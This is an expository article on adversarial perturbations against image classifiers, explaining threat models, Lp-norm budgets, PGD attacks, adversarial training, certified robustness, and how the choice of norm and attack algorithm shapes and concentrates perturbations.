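# The Structure of Adversarial Perturbations and What Norm-Bounded Robustness Tests Detect

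## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine learning model's input that someone computes to make the model err. Nearly all the research concerns image classifiers, which take an image and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In the best-known cases, a person cannot tell the altered image from the original, but the classifier labels only the original correctly. If x is the original image and x′ is the altered image, called an adversarial example, the perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x.

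A classifier f receives an image x as a list of numbers, called coordinates, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 coordinates. The classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Training reduces a loss L(x, y), which is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability and high when it does not. An attacker can instead change the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each coordinate, the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. Anyone who has the network's parameters can compute this gradient in one forward and one backward pass, and so learn which way to change each coordinate to raise the loss.

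According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the American standards agency, researchers were already evading spam filters with altered messages in 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks and reported finding one for every sample tried on every network studied. On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly under random noise that made them hardly readable, but none under computed perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then argued that these errors occur because tiny changes to thousands of coordinates, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output.

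### Threat models and budgets

Robustness is only meaningful if the attacker is limited. An attacker who could change every coordinate freely could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. A test therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The paper recommends testing against a white-box attacker, since a defence that works only while its design stays secret is of little use. Capabilities are the set of perturbations the attacker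 may use.

In most benchmarks this allowed set contains every perturbation δ whose size is within a budget ε and which keeps x + δ a valid image, with all coordinates between 0 and 1. This assumes that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. Other attacks call for different sets. A patch attack can rewrite one region of the image completely, and for malware the natural condition is that the altered program still does its damage, however many bytes differ. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and do not think it matches real threats well. They defend it as a well-defined exercise, and add that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. They do not claim the converse, and a model that passes may still fail under other threat models.

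### The four sizes

The size of a perturbation depends on the rule that turns its list of changes into one number. Suppose an input has four coordinates, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.99), and the perturbation is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The perturbed input is then x′ = (0.50, 0.50, 0.30, 0.99).

- The L0 size is the number of coordinates that change. ‖δ‖₀ = #{i : δᵢ ≠ 0} = 2.
- The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ| = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
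- The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length. ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity size is the largest single change. ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| = 0.4.

L0 is called a norm by custom, but it doesn't meet the definition, which requires that doubling a perturbation double its size. The L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes do double, while the L0 size stays the same. The L0 size also depends on whether coordinates or pixels are counted. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox of attacks, counts coordinates, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds three to the total instead of one.

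The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for brightness. Every coordinate may change by up to that amount at the same time. The largest change in the perturbation above is almost 13 times this budget, even though half of the coordinates don't change at all. None of the four sizes faithfully measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric perfectly captures human perceptual similarity, and they use the common ones because earlier work did.

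### The attacker's problem and how PGD solves it

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, sort attacks into two families by the problem they solve. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst perturbation of permitted size:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where d is the number of coordinates. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

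minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The fixed-budget attacker maximises the loss instead of the error because the loss changes smoothly enough for the attacker to follow its gradient uphill. The predicted label stays constant under almost every small step, so the gradient of the error is zero and gives no direction to move in.

One run of a minimum-norm attack tests robustness at many budgets. If it finds an error at size 0.02, the model is not robust on that input at any budget from 0.02 upwards. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot the share of inputs that survive against the budget and call the result the robustness–perturbation curve. A fixed-budget test yields a single point on this curve. In practice, attacks only approximate a solution to either the minimum-norm or the fixed-budget problem. The size that a minimum-norm attack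 finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, because a better search might have found a smaller perturbation.

The standard fixed-budget method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. Despite the name it climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss. One round of the L-infinity version is

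δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y))),

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input and Π is the projection, which moves a point to the nearest one in the allowed set.

Suppose that x is the four-coordinate input from before, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.02, and that the search starts from δ = 0, where the gradient is (1.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8). PGD uses only the signs, so every coordinate moves by the same amount and δ becomes (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, 0.02). All four changes are within the budget, but the last coordinate is now 1.01, which is not a valid brightness, so the projection cuts its change to 0.01. PGD then computes the gradient at the new point. If all four signs are now positive, the step leads to (0.04, 0, 0.04, 0.03), and the projection returns (0.03, 0, 0.03, 0.01). The second coordinate is back at its original value because the sign of the gradient there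 reversed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues cannot make that correction, because it takes a single step of the full length ε from the original input.

The step and the projection are different for other norms. Under L2, for instance, the projection scales any δ longer than ε down to length ε, and the limits on brightness may require a further adjustment. A full attack repeats the step and projection a set number of times, commonly from a random starting point, and may restart from several different points.

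PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest point of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per data set. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. Five images per data set is a small sample for a general claim, though the paper's tests with other attacks were consistent with it.

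### Adversarial training

The best-established defence turns the attack into training data. In ordinary training the parameters θ are chosen to lower the average loss on the original images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ].

At each training step, the procedure takes a batch of images, runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, and updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The attack has to run at every step because the directions in which the model is vulnerable change as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this with FGSM, training on a mixture of original and perturbed digits, and reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced single-step FGSM with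 PGD, using seven steps on CIFAR-10 within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Adversarial training multiplies the computation required, since each update includes a whole attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on such images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

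Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines attack success rate as the share of initially correct inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. Because the denominators differ, the two rates are only certain to add up to 100% if the model classified every input correctly before the attack.

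The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The attack therefore succeeded on 41.5 of every 87.3 images that the model had classified correctly, or about 48%. Cinà and colleagues instead divide by the whole test set and count an image that the model already got wrong as a success at size zero, so the success rate is one minus the robust accuracy, here 54.2%. Comparing success rates from different papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

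The score also depends on how thoroughly the attack searches the allowed set. Within the same budget of 8/255, that model's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20.

### When an attack fails, and when a proof exists

If PGD finds no error on an image, there may be none to find, or PGD may have converged to a local maximum of the loss and missed it. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues observe that one cannot tell from a high score alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Partly for this reason, the public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, instead of a single attack. Robustness inferred from failed attacks is called empirical.

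Certified robustness requires a proof, for a given input, that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the label. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes, and the running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially in the worst case. Faster methods use conservative approximations. Interval bound propagation, for example, starts with the range each input coordinate may take, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, through to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. But the ranges include combinations of values that no actual input produces, and they widen from layer to layer, so the method can fail to certify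 an input on which the model is robust.

True robust accuracy thus lies between two measurable numbers, the certified accuracy below and the accuracy under attack above. The gap can be wide, partly because adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, as Melis and colleagues note. Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate but not an empirical score. A score of 60%, for example, already allows for errors on the other 40% of inputs. Another common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent label, and its L2 guarantee holds only with high probability. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a certificate that holds with certainty applies only to the particular inputs someone has checked.

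### Two ways a test can miss a perturbation

A harmful perturbation may lie outside the allowed set. The four-coordinate δ from earlier changes one coordinate by 0.4, so an L-infinity test at 8/255 cannot find it, however long the search runs, and a certificate for that budget does not cover it. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attacker who produces such a perturbation has shown that the defence may be of limited use in practice, but has not broken it, because the defence was not claimed to resist that perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, add that a defence built for one type of perturbation typically offers no guarantee against others, and has sometimes made a model more vulnerable to them.

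The search may also miss a harmful perturbation that lies inside the allowed set. On at least a tenth of the test images, PGD with 20 steps found errors in Mądry and colleagues' model that FGSM had missed. A more deceptive cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient around an input is close to zero or points in a useless direction, so the search stalls even though adversarial examples are nearby. Tramèr and Boneh found it in a handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. The model seemed to withstand gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% once they added attacks that use no gradients.

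Failed searches can reverse a comparison between two tests. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) explains that shrinking the allowed set cannot raise the true worst-case risk. However, an attack with finite computing time sometimes finds more errors in the smaller set because the search goes better there. Longer runs, more restarts and different kinds of attack can all find perturbations that one search missed, and a valid certificate rules out such misses for the input it covers. Only a test with a different allowed set can detect a perturbation outside the original set.

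## How does the choice of norm shape a perturbation, and how is concentration measured?

The norm in a threat model sets the boundary of the allowed perturbations and affects their structure. L-infinity attacks usually change nearly every coordinate a little, while L1 attacks make larger changes to fewer coordinates. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where one can work out the best attack under each norm exactly.

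### The best attack on a linear score

A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. It returns one label if the total, w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, is above a threshold and the other label if it is below. A perturbation δ changes the total by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, regardless of the image. An attacker who needs a higher total chooses the δ within the budget that maximizes this sum. To lower the total, the attacker reverses the sign of every δᵢ.

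We again use the four-coordinate image x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.99), with weights w = (1.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), and ignore the limits on brightness for now.

Under an L-infinity budget, each coordinate can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker changes every coordinate by the full ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, so δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). The score rises by ε Σ |wᵢ|, which is ε times the L1 norm of w. With ε = 0.03, the gain is 0.03 × 2.6 = 0.078. The third coordinate changes as much as the first, although its weight is a fifteenth as large.

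Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that tiny changes add up, because with n weights of average size m, the gain is εmn. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that also outputs a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For this model, the sign perturbation is exactly the worst one in the L-infinity set.

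An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes across all coordinates to ε². Small changes use little of this budget, so the perturbation that raises the score most spreads across many coordinates, with larger changes where the weights are larger. Each change is proportional to its weight, δ = ε w/‖w‖₂, and the score rises by ε‖w‖₂. In the example, the four changes have the proportions 15 : −2 : 1 : 8.

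An L1 budget is shared too, but a change of 0.2 uses exactly twice as much of it as a change of 0.1, so spreading the same total change across several coordinates uses just as much of the budget. Each unit of change has the most effect at the coordinate with the largest weight, so the attacker puts the whole budget there. The gain is ε times the largest |wᵢ|.

In an image, the most heavily weighted coordinate soon reaches the end of its range. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) worked out the best L1 perturbation when every coordinate must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker pushes the most heavily weighted coordinate as far as it can go, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. With a budget of 0.9, the first coordinate can rise by 0.80. The fourth has the next-largest weight but can only rise from 0.99 to 1, which uses 0.01. The remaining 0.09 goes into lowering the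 second coordinate, so δ = (0.80, −0.09, 0, 0.01). If an image's coordinates are spread evenly over the range, each can move by one half on average, so a budget of ε should push about 2ε coordinates to their limits. The exact calculation gives slightly more, so at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, the best L1 perturbation would change about 25 of the 3,072 coordinates.

An L0 budget of k limits how many coordinates change but not how far, so only the pixel range keeps the gain finite. If every coordinate has the same room to move, the attacker changes the k coordinates with the largest weights. Otherwise, the attacker chooses the k coordinates with the largest products of weight and room. With k = 2, the fourth coordinate in the example would add 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, while the second, with a quarter of the weight, can fall by 0.5 and add 0.1. The best pair is therefore the first and second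 coordinates.

Geometrically, the L-infinity set is a box, and at each corner every coordinate has changed by the full ε. The L1 set is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where only one coordinate has changed. A linear score always reaches its maximum over either set at a corner. The L2 set is round, so the point that maximizes the score shifts smoothly as the score's weights change.

### One formula for all the norms

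L1, L2 and L-infinity are all Lp norms. For any p of at least 1, the Lp size of a perturbation δ is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. Each norm has a dual norm, whose exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, so the largest possible gain under an Lp budget of ε is ε‖w‖_q. The L-infinity gain therefore depends on the L1 size of the weights, and the L1 gain depends on their L-infinity size. L2 is its own dual, so the L2 gain depends on their L2 size.

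Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the perturbation that achieves this gain, with the network's gradient in place of w:

δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1).

They use the formula for p ≥ 2, but it holds for every p > 1. The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1), and it controls how strongly the attack favours large weights. Suppose one coordinate has twice the weight of another. The table shows how many times as much it changes.

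| p | Exponent q − 1 | Change at double the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.26 times |
| infinity | 0 | the same |

On a linear score, then, concentration rises steadily as p falls towards 1, and most of the rise happens close to 1.

### Where the linear argument weakens

A deep network's score is not linear, and the gradient, which takes the place of w, is exact only at the image itself. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a very large number of regions of the input space, but its weights differ between regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to compute every point where a straight line passes from one region to the next.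 They applied this method to lines from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The lines crossed many regions, more than lines in random directions did, although both ends would lie in the same region if Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation held in its strictest form. The gradient at the original image also differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

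Their result counts against the idea that one gradient describes the whole path. It weakens the argument about shape less, because PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so each step still has the form the linear argument predicts, even if the sum of the steps does not. Under L-infinity, a coordinate whose gradient keeps its sign ends up at the limit, while one whose gradient changes sign may end anywhere within the limits. Under L1, successive steps can change different coordinates, so the final perturbation may be less concentrated than any single step.

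The accuracy of the gradient's linear approximation depends on the perturbation's L2 size. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this by starting with perturbations that change every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by plus or minus 8/255, then resetting more and more of the coordinates to zero. This reduces the L2 size but leaves the L-infinity size at 8/255. The approximation error depended heavily on the L2 size and was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for random signs, in both normally and adversarially trained networks. The same L-infinity limit therefore allows some perturbations for which the linear approximation is fairly accurate and others for which it is poor.

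Adversarial training makes networks more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines in robustly trained networks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that the gradient at the image gives a good linear approximation across the whole set of perturbations used in training, even in the adversarial direction. On 10,000 ImageNet images, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports approximation errors about a hundred times smaller for robust models than for a standard one, though it tested random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. The linear argument should therefore describe adversarially trained models better than ordinary ones, at least within their training budget. An L1 attack can go beyond that budget. Changing twelve coordinates by 1 each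 gives an L2 size of about 3.5, twice the largest that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits on CIFAR-10.

### Measures of concentration

Since the norm only partly determines the shape, one has to measure the perturbations that an attack actually produces. Two recent studies use five measures between them. Shirian and colleagues report the peak change, the share of the total change in the most-altered coordinates, and the effective support. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use the Gini index and the Hoyer measure. For a perturbation of N coordinates, the definitions are:

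- The peak change is the L-infinity size, max |δᵢ|.
- The top-1% share is the part of Σ |δᵢ| that falls on the 1% of coordinates with the largest changes. In a CIFAR-10 image these are 31 coordinates.
- The effective support is S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂². If k coordinates change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, S = k. It runs from 1 to N.
- The Hoyer measure is (√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1). It is 0 when all coordinates change equally and 1 when only one changes.
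- The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. With the absolute changes sorted from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N, it equals 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ/‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N. It is 0 when all changes are equal and close to 1 when a single coordinate has all the change.

The ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ in the Hoyer measure is the square root of the effective support, so the two measures always agree on which of two perturbations with the same number of entries is sparser.

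Three perturbations can distribute the same total change of 4 differently over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Each has an L1 size of 4, a third of the usual L1 budget.

| | 4 coordinates change by 1 | 128 coordinates change by 1/32 | All 3,072 change by 1/768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 2 | 0.354 | 0.072 |
| Peak change (L-infinity size) | 1 | 0.0313 | 0.0013 |
| Top-1% share | 100% | 24% | 1% |
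| Effective support | 4 | 128 | 3,072 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Gini index | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0 |

The perturbation of four coordinates far exceeds the other two usual limits. Its peak is 32 times the L-infinity budget of 8/255, and its L2 size is four times the L2 budget of 0.5. The perturbation of 128 coordinates is within both, though only just under the L-infinity limit of 0.0314. At 8/255 each, a total change of 4 needs at least 127.5 coordinates, so 128 is the smallest number that fits. In general, the effective support is at least the L1 size divided by the L-infinity size. An L-infinity budget rules out a large total change on few coordinates, but it still allows small concentrated perturbations. For example, a change of 0.03 to one coordinate is within the budget and has an effective support of 1. The perturbation that changes every coordinate equally changes each by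 a third of one brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it.

The measures are sensitive to different things. The Gini index is nearly the same for 4 changed coordinates as for 128, because more than 95% of the image is unchanged in both cases, but the effective support differs by a factor of 32. Doubling a perturbation doubles the peak and leaves the other four measures unchanged. The L0 size is very sensitive to tiny changes. If the attacker who changes four coordinates by 1 also changes all the others by 0.0001, the L0 size jumps from 4 to 3,072, but the effective support rises only from 4 to 4.6. This is the main reason to prefer effective support for describing perturbations from an attack that rarely leaves a coordinate at exactly zero.

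None of the measures in the table depends on where in the image the changes are, so the same changes get identical scores whether they form a compact square or are scattered over the whole picture.

### Concentrated gradients

The same formula can describe a gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari apply it to the gradient g of the loss and show that it determines the angle θ between the best L2 step and the best L-infinity step:

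cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ √d) = √(S(g)/d),

where d is the number of coordinates. If all entries of the gradient have the same size, S equals d and the two steps point the same way. If the effective support is a quarter of d, the angle is 60 degrees. An L-infinity step then makes most of its changes at coordinates that barely affect the loss.

For a linear score with weights w, effective support also shows how much an attacker gains by computing a perturbation instead of guessing. Changing each input by ε with the best choice of signs raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, while random signs typically change it by about ε‖w‖₂, up or down. The ratio of the first change to the second is the square root of the effective support of w. This ratio is about 55 for 3,072 equal weights, but when only a few weights are large, random noise does nearly as well as a computed perturbation.

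Mehouachi and Jabari propose that concentrated gradients cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on single-step attacks such as FGSM remains robust to FGSM but suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the effective support of the gradient dropped sharply just as the collapse began. They then chose p separately for each training image, lowering it when the gradient was concentrated. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network this way at a budget of 6/255, it kept 19.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.08% after plain FGSM training. The drop in effective support could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. A remedy derived from the hypothesis did work, but so do others, including a method that adds noise, which reached 17.1% in the same comparison.

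### No usual budget covers the others

The set of all perturbations within a budget is called a ball, even when it has corners. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, none of the three balls contains another. One perturbation from each ball, or two, is enough to show it:

- A change of 8/255 to every coordinate is within the L-infinity budget. Its L2 size is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, and its L1 size is about 96. Both are far over the limit.
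- An L1 budget of 12 lets one coordinate cross its entire range. This perturbation has an L2 size of 1 and an L-infinity size of 1.
- An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to a single coordinate, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. Spread evenly over the image, the same L2 size comes with an L1 size of about 28.

Croce and Hein (2019) state the general condition in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. When p < q, neither the lₚ-ball of radius εₚ nor the l_q-ball of radius ε_q contains the other if ε_q < εₚ < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q, where d is the number of coordinates. The upper limit grows with d, so larger images allow a wider range of budgets that meet this condition.

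They also checked whether the perturbations that attacks find overlap in practice. On four data sets, they ran PGD against normally trained networks with smaller budgets than usual (for CIFAR-10, 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity). No adversarial example from the L1 attack was inside the L-infinity ball, and none from the L-infinity attack was inside the L1 ball. The perturbations from the L2 attack were all inside the L-infinity ball on two data sets of small greyscale images, but only 16% were on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on traffic signs.

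The lack of overlap between L1 and L-infinity is surprising because, as Croce and Hein note, most of the L1 ball's volume is inside the L-infinity ball. A random point in the L1 ball spreads its change thinly over thousands of coordinates, and only a deliberate search reaches the corners. But PGD also tends to use its whole budget, which pushes its results away from the region the balls share. The zeros therefore show that the two attacks find different perturbations, but the shared region may still contain harmful ones.

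### What L1 and L-infinity guarantees imply together

Suppose that someone has proved, for one image, that no perturbation in the L1 ball or in the L-infinity ball changes the label. Some protection then follows for every norm in between. Croce and Hein calculated exactly how much, by finding the smallest perturbation that is outside both balls. Its Lp size is

(ε∞ᵖ + (ε₁ − ε∞)ᵖ / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

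This perturbation has one coordinate at the L-infinity limit and the rest of the L1 budget spread evenly over the others, so scaling it up even slightly takes it out of both balls. With an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its L2 size is 0.218. The two proofs together guarantee robustness only up to that size, which is less than half the usual L2 budget of 0.5 and barely more than the 0.217 that follows from the L1 proof alone.

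For a linear classifier the guarantee is much stronger. The inputs that it assigns to one label form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays inside. If all perturbations in both balls are harmless, so is every point on a line between a perturbation from one and a perturbation from the other. Those points fill the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains them both. The smallest perturbation outside the hull has an Lp size of

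ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and q is the dual exponent. This no longer depends on the number of coordinates. For L2 it is close to √(ε₁ε∞), and with the usual budgets it comes to 0.614. A linear classifier with both guarantees would therefore also be robust at the usual L2 budget, while for an arbitrary classifier no such conclusion follows.

A ReLU network benefits from the larger figure only if it is linear over a big enough region around the image. Croce and Hein therefore added a penalty to training that pushes both the decision boundaries and the borders of the linear regions away from the training images, in L1 and in L-infinity distance. On CIFAR-10, at their smaller budgets, they certified 35.4% of 1,000 test images against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations at once. No other training method in the comparison got above 2%. Their method lowered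 accuracy on unaltered images to 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for normal training.

Certificates for one norm did not carry over to another in these tests. One network trained for provable L-infinity robustness was certified on 52% of the images under L-infinity and on none under L1. Attacks found L1 errors on only about 52% of the images, so the missing certificates for the rest may be due to the proof method rather than the network.

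### Norms between L1 and L2

In February 2026, Eilers and colleagues published the most systematic measurements of how p affects the shape of perturbations. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, with an extra value at 1.01. They attacked five convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and VGG-19) and four transformers (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the tiny and small versions of Swin v2). Every network was pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers102 and a set of German traffic signs. They also made adversarially trained versions, using training batches in which three quarters of the images were adversarial examples with p drawn at random between 1 and 2.

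Norms are awkward to compare because a budget of 1 means something quite different under L1 than under L2. Eilers and colleagues matched budgets by their effect, choosing for each network, data set and p the budget at which accuracy fell to one third of its original value. Differences in shape are therefore not simply a result of one attack being stronger.

Besides concentration, they measured smoothness, since sparse and smooth perturbations may both be harder to notice. For two of their three measures, they blurred the perturbation, once with a Gaussian filter and once by removing high frequencies, and recorded how much it changed. Blurring changes a smooth perturbation very little. For the third, they predicted each pixel from the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels and recorded the error.

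Averaged over networks and data sets, smoothness rose with p and levelled off at around p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p increased, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3. For the adversarially trained networks, this peak was the highest value in the whole range, so L1, which people choose to get sparse perturbations, did not give the sparsest ones.

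To find the best balance, Eilers and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p that made the lowest one as high as possible. For convolutional networks, the best p was close to 1.3, with or without adversarial training. For transformers, it varied more but was mostly between 1.4 and 1.5. The best p for the tiny Swin network, for example, was 1.3 after normal training and 1.7 after adversarial training. The researchers recommend values from 1.3 to 1.5. This recommendation depends on the rescaling, which gives a measure that hardly changes with p as much weight as one that changes a lot. They did not test whether people find these perturbations harder to see.

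### The algorithm matters as well as the norm

The linear formula cannot explain a peak at 1.3, since it predicts the greatest concentration at p = 1. Eilers and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to a change of algorithm. At p = 1 they used L1-APGD, an adaptive version of PGD for L1. For every other value they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which works for any p above 1. In each round it computes the best perturbation within the pixel range for a linear approximation of the loss, and moves towards it. Although L1 and L1.01 are almost the same norm, the two algorithms gave clearly different perturbations. Eilers and colleagues mostly describe the L1-APGD perturbations as less sparse, and their counts of changed pixels agree for most models, but one passage describes them as more sparse.

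The switch can explain a jump between p = 1 and p = 1.01, but not the peak itself, because Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced the perturbations on both sides of the peak. The peak may occur because each round near p = 1 concentrates on a few coordinates, but not always the same ones, so the finished perturbation contains all of them. The study did not test this explanation, but the pixel counts are consistent with it. On the transformers, attacks with p near 1 changed a large share of the pixels, and after adversarial training they changed nearly all of them. Eilers and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training is especially effective against sparse attacks. Their training included such attacks, so the result is weak evidence about models trained only on L-infinity perturbations.

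Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* that two attacks can produce perturbations of different shapes under the same norm. They used 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-label subset of ImageNet, and measured density by ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, the square root of the effective support. For the fixed-budget problem, they compared APGD with PWCF, a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation. For the minimum-norm problem, they compared PWCF with FAB, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface. As expected, L1 perturbations were the sparsest and L-infinity perturbations the densest, but PWCF's perturbations varied much more in density than those of APGD or FAB.

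Attackers commonly maximise either the cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss, or the margin, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct one. These two losses also led to different distributions of density, more so with PWCF than with APGD.

They attribute this to the usual budgets being larger than necessary. They estimated the smallest L1 perturbation that causes an error for each of 88 CIFAR-10 images, and the usual budget of 12 was well above these estimates. With a budget that large, the allowed set extends far across the decision boundary and contains many successful perturbations, some dense and some sparse. The one an attack returns depends on the solver and the loss.

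Suppose the score is linear. If the budget is only just sufficient, only the best perturbation succeeds, and the norm determines its shape. If the budget is twice what is needed, every perturbation with at least half the maximum gain succeeds. With equal weights and an L-infinity limit, that includes changing only half of the coordinates. The linear argument is therefore a better guide to the smallest harmful perturbations than to those that a fixed-budget attack returns. This also makes it less surprising that L1 attacks on standard models still mostly succeeded when Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single coordinate.

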